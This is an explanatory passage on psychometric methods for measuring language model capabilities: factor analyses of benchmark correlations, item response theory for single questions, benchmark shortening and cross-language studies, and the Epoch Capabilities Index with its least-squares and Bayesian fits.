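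Burnell and colleagues conclude that language model capabilities are "not monolithic", which is compatible with a large general factor. The mean correlation among the 27 tests is 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. The rotation spread that common variance over three correlated factors.

### A general factor without a one-factor model

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU subjects, and the others were HellaSwag, GSM8K and Winogrande. All 66 pairwise correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of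 0.73.

They began with a confirmatory model taken from research on human intelligence, in which a general factor sits above four narrower abilities: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. This model failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. They then ran a parallel analysis, which suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly, with a Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) of 0.814. A two-factor model raised the TLI only to 0.870 and gave HellaSwag a suspicious loading of 1.07, and its factors correlated at 0.78.

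The correlations among four of the tests show why a one-factor model couldn't work. Two composites of MMLU subjects, one on law and ethics and one on health, correlate at 0.98, so in a one-factor model both must have loadings of about 0.99. GSM8K correlates with them at 0.73 and 0.75, so its loading must be about 0.75. A mathematics composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics correlates with them at 0.84 and 0.86, so its loading must be about 0.86. The model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.75 × 0.86, or about 0.64, between GSM8K and the mathematics composite, but the observed correlation is 0.80. With 591 models, the standard error is about 0.015, so chance can't explain the gap.

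The two mathematics tests share something that the knowledge tests lack. A one-factor model can't represent this, so it scores worse on fit indices. The general factor can still be large, because all the tests correlate positively with each other, and most of the correlations are strong. Rejecting a one-factor model means only that one factor isn't enough to explain all the correlations.

Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, in which all 12 tests loaded on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also loaded on a group factor. They allowed three pairs of similar tests, such as European and US history, to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with a mean loading of 0.81. The mathematics composite had the highest loading, at 0.96. The group factor was weaker, with a mean loading of 0.50.

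This model fitted well on three of the four indices (CFI 0.984, TLI 0.977, SRMR 0.025). The RMSEA of 0.089 exceeded the researchers' own limit of 0.08, but they excused this because the SRMR was so low. More seriously, they chose the model after several others had failed, and added one of the extra correlations because the software suggested it. Although the model is confirmatory in form, they built it by exploring the data, so it would need testing on new language models.

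They report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. Entering their average loading and average correlation into the formula above gives about 0.87, so they may have calculated it differently. With either value, ranking these models by their average score over the 12 tests would mostly rank them on the general factor.

The factor is stronger than in people, whose scores on cognitive tests usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac suggest this is partly because the language model tests were more reliable, since some had thousands of questions. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63. They also acknowledge that the tests were too similar and that none measured spatial ability, which may have inflated the general factor.

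Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac had argued earlier that an intelligence test must present new problems. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so a high score may show that a model has learned the material, as a school exam score does, without showing that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

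### One factor in 156 newer models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with harder benchmarks. They used scores from 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own evaluations. The benchmarks included doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and tasks in a computer terminal. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the science questions.

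Finding a single factor across such different tasks is good evidence that the general factor doesn't arise only because MMLU subjects resemble one another. It doesn't show that one factor is enough. Haznitrama and colleagues report loadings but no fit indices, and a one-factor model failed on Ilić and Gignac's data even though parallel analysis had also suggested one factor there.

The 65.6% figure comes from a bifactor model, in which the group factor accounts for some of the variance that a single factor would otherwise explain. The correlations in Ilić and Gignac's data imply that PC1 would account for at least 75% of the variance, so the increase from 65.6% to 75% isn't evidence that the general factor has grown.

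### Why the number of factors differs

The table below compares the studies and adds a larger analysis from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which covers 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The last column gives a minimum for PC1's share of the total variance, calculated from the published correlations, loadings or eigenvalues. For the Danish suite, it gives the reported value instead.

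| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Reported share of the largest factor | PC1, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3, correlated | 33% of total variance | 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 group | 66% of total variance | 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance | 75% |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | 1 | 93–95% of the factors' variance | 75% |
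| *Quantifying construct validity* | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance | 62% |

Studies report between one and five factors, with reported shares of variance ranging from 33% to 95%. When variance is measured the same way, the first component explains most of it in every study. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from choices about what counts as a factor and how to divide up the variance.

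The factors a study finds depend heavily on its choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM included several next-token prediction tasks, which none of the other studies had. Near-duplicate tests have a similar effect, as with Spearman's pairs of Latin and French exercises. Two history tests that correlate at 0.97 need either their own factor or an exception in the factor model. A different kind of test can also fall outside the general factor. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a picture-based pattern test used to measure human reasoning, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

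The results depend on which models are sampled and how many. A wide range of model sizes or capabilities strengthens all the correlations, and the general factor may partly measure size. A larger sample makes small factors easier to distinguish from noise. Holm and colleagues applied their procedure to a leaderboard of 2,859 models and six benchmarks, where the second factor passed parallel analysis with only 3% of the factors' variance. In their own data on 83 models, the second factor had 7% and did not pass.

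On that larger leaderboard, the Kaiser criterion gave one factor and parallel analysis gave two. Neither rule checks whether the chosen factors reproduce the correlations. A simulation study that Ilić and Gignac cite found that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, yet parallel analysis supports up to three.

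The scale of the scores can matter as much as any of these choices. Like principal component analysis, ordinary factor analysis assumes straight-line relationships, which don't suit scores with a floor and a ceiling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compares five-factor models of raw scores with models of the same scores after undoing an S-shaped curve. Undoing the curve stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling. With raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and the second for 16%. After the transformation, the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The fit also improved, with RMSEA falling from 0.088 to 0.062. The thesis attributes the dominant factor mainly to model size, but the transformation split the variance more evenly whether or not the equations included size, so the assumed shape of the curve was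 enough to produce the split.

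## Item response models fitted to single questions

Item response theory (IRT) fits a separate S-shaped curve to each question, which a language model gets either right or wrong.

### The response curve

Suppose that ability multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly and that difficulty divides them. If P is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are P / (1 − P). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction:

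log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Here θ is the model's ability and b the question's difficulty. Solving for P gives the one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit higher it has 73%, and two units higher 88%. The two-parameter model also gives each question a slope a:

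P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly if the slope is 0.5 and an 88% chance if the slope is 2. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, around 25% on a question with four options.

Truong and Koyejo note that language models often give the same answer every time when the randomness in their output is switched off. In that case, a 73% chance of a correct answer is better understood as the share of questions of that difficulty that the model gets right, since repeated attempts at one question would all have the same result.

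### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Suppose model A answers the first two of three questions correctly and model B answers only the first correctly. The models' abilities and the questions' difficulties are unknown. Choosing the values that make these answers most probable doesn't work, because both models got question 1 right and the fit keeps improving as its difficulty falls towards minus infinity. Both got question 3 wrong, so the fit also keeps improving as that question's difficulty rises towards infinity.

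A common solution is to assume beforehand that abilities and difficulties each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the one-parameter model, the best estimates then satisfy two conditions:

θ = the model's correct answers − its expected correct answers

b = the question's expected correct answers − its actual correct answers

The expected numbers are sums of the probabilities P, which themselves depend on θ and b, so a program has to alternate between the two. If it starts with both abilities at 0, it gets difficulties of −0.67, 0 and 0.67. With those difficulties, the abilities become 0.30 for A and −0.30 for B. Another round moves the outer difficulties to −0.68 and 0.68, and after that nothing changes to two decimal places. These are the resulting probabilities of a correct answer:

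| | Question 1 (b = −0.68) | Question 2 (b = 0) | Question 3 (b = 0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0.30) | 73% | 57% | 41% |
| Model B (θ = −0.30) | 59% | 43% | 27% |

Model A answers 2 questions correctly, compared with an expected number of about 1.7, which gives an estimated ability of 0.3. The estimates stay close to zero because six answers are too few to outweigh the starting assumption, but they would spread out with more data.

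### What the Rasch model guarantees

Dividing A's odds on a question by B's odds gives e^(θ_A − b) / e^(θ_B − b) = e^(θ_A − θ_B). The difficulty b cancels, so in the example A's odds are 1.8 times B's on all three questions. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, meaning that the comparison between two test-takers doesn't depend on which questions they answered. If it holds, two models can be compared even if they took different sets of questions, provided someone has already estimated the difficulties on a common scale.

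Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers also contains all the information that the answers give about ability. When we multiply the probabilities of a language model's answers together, θ and the answers appear together only in the factor e^(θS), where S is the number correct. Two language models that each get two of the three questions right therefore receive the same ability estimate, even if one missed the hardest question and the other the easiest. As Truong and Koyejo note, this justifies reporting plain accuracy on a benchmark, but only if the Rasch model fits.

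Both guarantees fail when slopes differ. The ratio of A's odds of a correct answer to B's becomes e^(a(θ_A − θ_B)), where a is the question's slope, so A's advantage is larger on steeper questions. A sum weighted by slope has to replace the number correct. If three questions have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2, a model that gets only the last two right scores 3, and a model that gets only the first two right scores 1.5.

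When two questions have different slopes, which one is harder can depend on the model's ability. For example, one question might have a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0, and another a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0.5. A model with ability −1 has a 12% chance of answering the first correctly and a 32% chance on the second. For a model with ability 2, the chances are 98% and 68%. As long as all the slopes are positive, a more able model has a better chance on every question.

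Followers of Rasch discard questions that don't fit his model because they think those questions measure something else. Other psychometricians keep the questions and estimate a slope for each one. Truong and Koyejo use the simpler Rasch model where it fits well enough.

### Why a question measures best near its own difficulty

If a model is almost certain to get a question right, seeing it do so tells us very little. The mathematics of item information makes this precise. A small increase in ability raises P at a rate of aP(1 − P), which is highest when P is 50%. The random variation in a single right-or-wrong answer has variance P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information:

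I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 100 questions of slope 1, the standard error is 0.20 for a model that has a 50% chance of answering each correctly, 0.33 at 90% and 1.0 at 99%. Measuring a model with the same precision therefore takes about 25 times as many questions when it scores 99% as when it scores 50%.

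A steeper slope makes a question more informative only about language models whose ability is close to the question's difficulty. Doubling the slope from 1 to 2 quadruples the information at that difficulty, but two units away it reduces the information from 0.10 to 0.07.

Even a very hard benchmark can be imprecise for the best models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson) tested 29 models on the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The models all failed the same 85 questions, so those questions couldn't help rank them. Information from the other 428 was highest at an ability of −0.35, close to where most of the models were, and dropped sharply above 0, where the strongest ones were. The details are uncertain because each question's slope and difficulty were estimated from only 29 answers.

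Sharma and colleagues also report an omega hierarchical of 0.998 and conclude that the questions measure a single reasoning factor. The value is weak evidence for that conclusion because they calculated it from a model that allows only one ability. With 428 questions, the formula would give 0.99 even if every question had a loading of 0.5.

### Six benchmarks in 858 questions

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used item information to shorten six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, where 5,055 models had been tested on all six. They removed questions that nearly every model got right or that had no relation to the total score, and used random sampling to cut each benchmark to 350 questions. After fitting response curves, they divided the ability range into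 bands and picked the most informative question in each band. This reduced 28,632 questions to 858, or 3%.

Answers to those 858 questions were enough to predict held-out models' full benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and their average score across all six benchmarks with a typical error of 0.58 points.

Item information accounts for only part of the improvement. For each benchmark, Kipnis and colleagues also tried 10,000 random subsets of the same size, and the best of these had errors averaging about 1.7 points. Choosing questions by information reduced that to 1.6. The rest of the improvement came from using the answers on all six benchmarks to predict each score, which works because the benchmarks overlap so much.

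Kipnis and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the six ability estimates. One factor accounted for 79.3% of the total variance, with loadings from 0.77 for GSM8K to 0.97 for WinoGrande. So a large general factor can remain after switching from raw scores to an S-shaped curve, although the same switch split the largest factor in the BIG-Bench Hard data. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kipnis and colleagues had already reduced each benchmark to a single ability, which removed any second ability within it. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) analyzed the 858 individual questions instead and described three factors: quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. They found no decisive ranking among the leading models.

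The main weakness of the metabench data is that many of the language models are fine-tuned versions of others, whereas item response models assume that test-takers answer independently. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to testing "several batches of clones". When they kept only the latest model from each user, the distribution of scores hardly changed, but this check doesn't remove all related models because different users often start from the same base model. The held-out models were also a random tenth of the same collection, so errors could be larger for a model unlike those in the collection.

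### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* introduced the WILD dataset in April 2026. The dataset has far fewer models but a much wider range of tests. It contains answers from 65 models to all 109,564 questions in 163 tasks, including mathematics, programming, medicine and reading comprehension.

Its response model gives each language model a general ability θ plus a few further abilities t₁, t₂ and so on, which each question weights differently:

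P(correct) = σ(a(θ + k₁t₁ + k₂t₂ + … − b))

Each question has its own weights k. The fitting procedure also favors solutions in which the general ability alone predicts answers well, which keeps the estimates stable when there are few answers.

The researchers estimated the questions' parameters from the answers of 55 models and tested the method on the other 10, repeating this with 20 random splits. For each test model, a program chose questions one at a time, picking the one that would most reduce the uncertainty left by the answers so far. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks it hadn't drawn any questions from, with a mean error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6. Some of this error is unavoidable because the researchers checked each prediction against 128 questions per task. For a model that gets half of them right, chance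 alone would produce an average error of about 3.5 points.

The tasks were new only to the 10 test models. The other 55 had already answered every question, so the difficulty of each question was known. The result shows that a few answers can place a new model among existing ones, but it does not cover tasks that no model has tried.

The comparison with a single-ability model is more relevant to whether one factor is enough. With 16 questions, an ordinary two-parameter model did about as well as the model with several abilities. With 128 questions, the model with several abilities was more accurate on every task, especially in mathematics. One number therefore captures most of what can be learned from a few answers, but several abilities capture more when there is more data.

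Some questions also need far longer prompts and answers than others. When the program took this into account, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach an error of 7 points.

### Do the parameters carry over between languages?

A common scale requires each question to have the same difficulty for every model. If two models have no questions in common, we can compare them only if we have already estimated their questions' difficulties from other models' answers. If a new model's questions are all one unit easier for it than we estimated, for example because they leaked into its training data, we will estimate its ability one unit too high, and we can't detect the error from its total score.

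Translated benchmarks can test this, because the same models can answer the same questions in several languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and 400 MMLU questions in seven. They fitted the response curves separately in each language and compared the results using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all languages rank the questions identically. Unrelated rankings would give about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

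| | MGSM | MMLU, by subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Slope (two-parameter model) | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |

Question difficulty carried over moderately well across languages, but slopes barely did, and in at least one subject area they agreed no better than chance. Estimation noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because within the same language, slopes estimated from two separate halves of the models agreed strongly.

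Some languages are harder for models overall, but this matters little if every question becomes harder by the same amount. Dhar and colleagues tested for uneven shifts by aligning question difficulties in each language with those in English, using the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank was most stable. Of the remaining questions, 48.3% in MGSM and 31.8% in MMLU still differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. The problem was worst in Swahili, where it affected 69% of the tested MMLU questions.

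The one-parameter model has an advantage over the two-parameter model when questions have to work in several languages. Dhar and colleagues kept the more informative half of the MMLU questions in one language and used them to rank new language models in another. The rankings correlated with those from the full test at 0.88 for the one-parameter model and 0.78 for the two-parameter model. But choosing questions by their average accuracy, without a response model, also gave 0.88.

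A translated question is a different text, so its difficulty may change more than an English question's when a new type of model answers it. Dhar and colleagues tested only small models, so their results don't establish whether difficulties estimated on older models hold for reasoning models. They do show that a question's difficulty can change, and that researchers can detect the change with question-level data.

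### What averages hide

An item response model fitted to individual answers can help distinguish faulty questions from hard ones, which a benchmark average can't do. A question with the wrong answer marked as correct may have a slope near zero or negative, meaning that strong models do no better on it than weak ones.

An average can also make steady progress look slow. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark have a difficulty of −3 and the other half a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1. A model that improves from an ability of −1 to 1 would go from 45% to 55%, because it can already do most of the easy half and still fails most of the hard half. If every question had a difficulty of 0, the same improvement would take it from 27% to 73%. Individual answers show the gap between the two halves, and item information gives the model's ability estimate a suitably large margin of error. The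 single curve that Ho and colleagues fit to a whole benchmark has no separate term for such a gap.

Question-level data on frontier models is scarce because developers usually publish only averages, so researchers have to run the models themselves. Sharma and colleagues started with 37 models and dropped eight that were missing too many answers, in some cases because of empty outputs or safety filters. The main WILD analysis leaves out reasoning models because they cost more to run and have extra settings, such as how long to reason. In a small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks, turning reasoning on did not clearly reduce accuracy.

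Estimating a question's curve takes many models of varied ability, so money alone wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Kipnis and colleagues had thousands of models and still considered that few for the number of questions, and only a handful of models are at the frontier at any one time. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses benchmark averages, which are available for many more frontier models than question-level results are.

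## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets around the shortage of question-level data by treating a whole benchmark as one question. A model's average score takes the place of a right or wrong answer in the two-parameter item response model:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the same S-shaped curve used for single questions. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can have ratings on the same scale.

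The fit uses only benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date, developer or compute, so any higher estimates for newer models come from their scores.

### Equal difficulty, different slopes

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Solving the formula for C gives the capability at which a model should reach a score of p:

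C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

The logarithm is −1.39 for a score of 20% and 1.39 for a score of 80%, so a model has to gain 2.77 / α ECI points to go from one to the other. That is about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The table gives Epoch AI's expected scores for capabilities of 140, 145 and 150, with two more rows calculated from the same formula.

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
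| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

Near the middle of the range, one ECI point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. If scores on both benchmarks typically differ from the curve by 10 percentage points, one WeirdML score gives a model's ECI to within about 5 points, and one ARC-AGI score gives it to within about 2. But ARC-AGI is close to saturation at an ECI of 160, where WeirdML still has a quarter of its range left.

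Epoch AI says performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. Under the formula, this is true only for strong models, because a benchmark, like a single question, is most informative about models whose capability is close to its difficulty.

Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, with a wider range giving a shallower slope. The slope could also be shallow because the benchmark depends partly on something other than general capability, and the average scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

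### Linking models with no benchmark in common

Suppose model P has taken only benchmark X and model S only benchmark Y, while models Q and R have taken both:

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | – | 73% | 2.5 |

We get the last column by converting each score p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal α(C − D). On X, the log odds are 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. If we set X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, these are also the three models' capabilities. On Y, the log odds are −2 for Q and 0 for R. Q and R are therefore 2 apart on Y but only 1 apart on X, so Y's slope is 2. R scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty equals R's capability, which is 2. S has log odds of 1 on Y. Dividing by the slope of 2 puts S's capability half a unit above Y's difficulty, at 2.5.

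P and S are now on the same scale even though they never took the same test. Linking the tests requires at least two shared models, because R alone would give us Y's difficulty but not its slope. We could not then place S, which would be half a unit above R if the slope were 2 and two units above R if the slope were 0.5.

The estimate for S also depends on other models' scores. If Q had scored 18% on Y instead of 12%, Y's slope would fall to 1.5 and S would rise to 2.7, even though S's own score would be the same. Real data have many overlapping benchmarks and no exact solution, so a program searches for the values that fit all the scores best.

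### The original least-squares fit

Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, published the method in late 2025. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights.

The index assigns a capability to each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope to each of 38 benchmarks, for a total of 255 parameters. Two are fixed by convention, and the other 253 are estimated from 1,324 scores. That is about five scores per estimated parameter, and seven per model on average.

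Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup. The other scores came from outside sources, which may have used different prompts or tools for different models. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. They excluded systems built for a particular benchmark, such as the many specialized coding agents for SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software bugs).

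The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize

Σ (score − σ(α(C − D)))² + penalty

where the sum covers every filled cell of the score matrix. The penalty grows with the squares of the parameters and has a default strength of 0.1. Like the bell-curve assumption in question-level models, it keeps the estimates from running off to infinity. The whole fit takes a few seconds.

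Even with the penalty, difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are uncertain. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 5% on a new test. The test's difficulty is 164 if its slope is 0.21 and 187 if its slope is 0.08, and a few low scores aren't enough to determine the slope. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### Two choices that fix the scale

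The formula leaves the scale's zero point and unit undetermined. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores don't change either. Dividing all capabilities and difficulties by some number k and multiplying all slopes by k also has no effect, because

kα(C/k − D/k) = α(C − D)

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81, and GPT-5 (high) has 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates only slightly.

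The published index uses two models as anchors instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converting to it is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The two anchor models are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart in the index, so one unit is worth about 24 points:

ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

This puts GPT-4 at about 125. The conversion is approximate because it uses GPT-5 (high) as the upper anchor, whereas *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Epoch AI used the medium setting at launch.

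### What a point is worth

The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula makes these gains equal only in the sense that each multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. That factor is 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

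*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores, as they do with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Ho and colleagues' results support this. They replaced the S-curve with a line that rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat before and after. It fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, but it implies different distances between models. On the S-curve, going from 95% to 98% takes as much added capability as going from 50% to 72%. On the straight line, it takes only as much as going from 50% to 53%.

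Such choices affect the distances between models' scores more than the models' ranking. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar capability scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Zhu then dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data. The new and old model rankings correlated at 0.998, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, a large change when the main estimate was a fall of 0.73. The trend moved despite the similar rankings because it depends on how far apart the models are on the scale.

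An ECI value is easiest to interpret as a set of expected scores. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on the competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath.

### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on replacing least squares with a Bayesian model, keeping the same formula for the expected score. The model starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it using the scores. This produces a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope.

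| | 2025 paper | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One best value for each parameter | A probability distribution for each parameter |
| Noise | The same for all scores | A separate level for each benchmark, shrinking near 0% and 100% |
| Limit on extreme values | Penalty on large parameters | Priors |
| Zero point and unit during fitting | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Difficulties add up to 0 and slopes multiply to 1 |
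| Uncertainty | The change in a parameter that raises the loss by 5% | 90% credible interval |

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The paper's error bars showed how far a parameter could move before the fit became 5% worse, but that threshold doesn't correspond to a probability. The published index already had 90% intervals before the switch. For example, Epoch AI gave o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

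#### How the noise works

Least squares treats a miss of 5 percentage points as equally serious on every benchmark. In the new version, each benchmark has a noise level s, and scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation around it is

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

With s = 0.1, the noise is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. The fit estimates s from the data, so it gives less weight to benchmarks whose scores often deviate from the curve. If two benchmarks have the same slope and noise levels of 0.05 and 0.2, a mid-range score on the less noisy one gets roughly 16 times as much weight.

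The noise includes far more than luck on individual questions. The score on a test of N independent questions has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/N), so s = 0.1 corresponds to a test of 25 questions. A benchmark with thousands of questions may still be this noisy, because models have different strengths and evaluators use different set-ups. Adding more questions of the same kind would barely reduce that noise.

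The assumption about noise matters most for high scores. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index in which the noise is the same at every score. In that version, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The margin grows about fivefold because the curve relating ECI to score flattens near the top. If the noise shrank at high scores, as Epoch AI now assumes, the margin would only about double.

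The beta distribution can't produce perfect scores, so Epoch AI clips them to 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) found that the results depend on how these scores are clipped.

#### Priors and intervals

The fitting procedure starts by treating all values between −50 and 50 on a raw scale as equally likely for each capability and difficulty. Item response models commonly start with a bell curve instead, which pulls estimates for test-takers with little data towards the average. To limit errors from sparse data, Epoch AI includes a language model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

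The priors for slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, so the fit also estimates how much these typically vary between benchmarks. If the spread parameter for slopes is 0.5, its prior median, about two-thirds of slopes should lie between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median slope. A new benchmark with three scores then gets a slope close to those of other benchmarks, unless its own scores are strong evidence for a different one.

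The resulting distributions have no simple formula, so a program approximates them by drawing thousands of complete sets of parameters, in which more plausible values turn up more often. Strong correlations between capabilities, difficulties and slopes slow the sampling, so Epoch AI estimates them in a short pilot run and uses the estimates in the main run. This cuts the number of draws per chain from about 12,000 to 1,000 without changing the results.

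A model's published ECI is the mean of its draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the formula and priors are right, the model's capability has a 90% probability of being in that interval. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that a single number describes the model badly or that a different set of benchmarks would have produced a different ECI.

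Each draw contains a capability estimate for every model, so the share of draws in which model A is ahead of model B estimates the probability that A is better. This is more accurate than checking whether their intervals overlap. If both models were tested on the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts both capability estimates in the same direction and partly cancels out of the difference.

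Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An error in the estimated distance between these two anchors has a larger effect on the scores of models further from them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the fit made the raw gap between the anchors 5% too wide, a model that should score 174 would score 172.

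### How well the index predicts benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues checked their original fit by comparing predicted with actual scores on each benchmark. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so the figures measure how well one number per model summarizes the existing data, not how well it predicts new results.

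The comparison between the S-curve and the straight line included ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from the other nine tenths. The two performed about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.0098 and 0.0095, which correspond to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The R² of about 0.86 in that comparison is higher than the figures for single benchmarks, probably in part because it covers all the benchmarks together, so capturing the large differences in difficulty between them raises it.

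A 10-point error is small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on most unsaturated tests, but it can easily exceed the difference between two rival models released in the same month. Some errors follow a pattern by developer. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Comparison with METR's time horizons

A stronger test is whether the index predicts results outside its own data, such as the time horizons measured by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to complete software tasks that the model completes with a given probability. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour.

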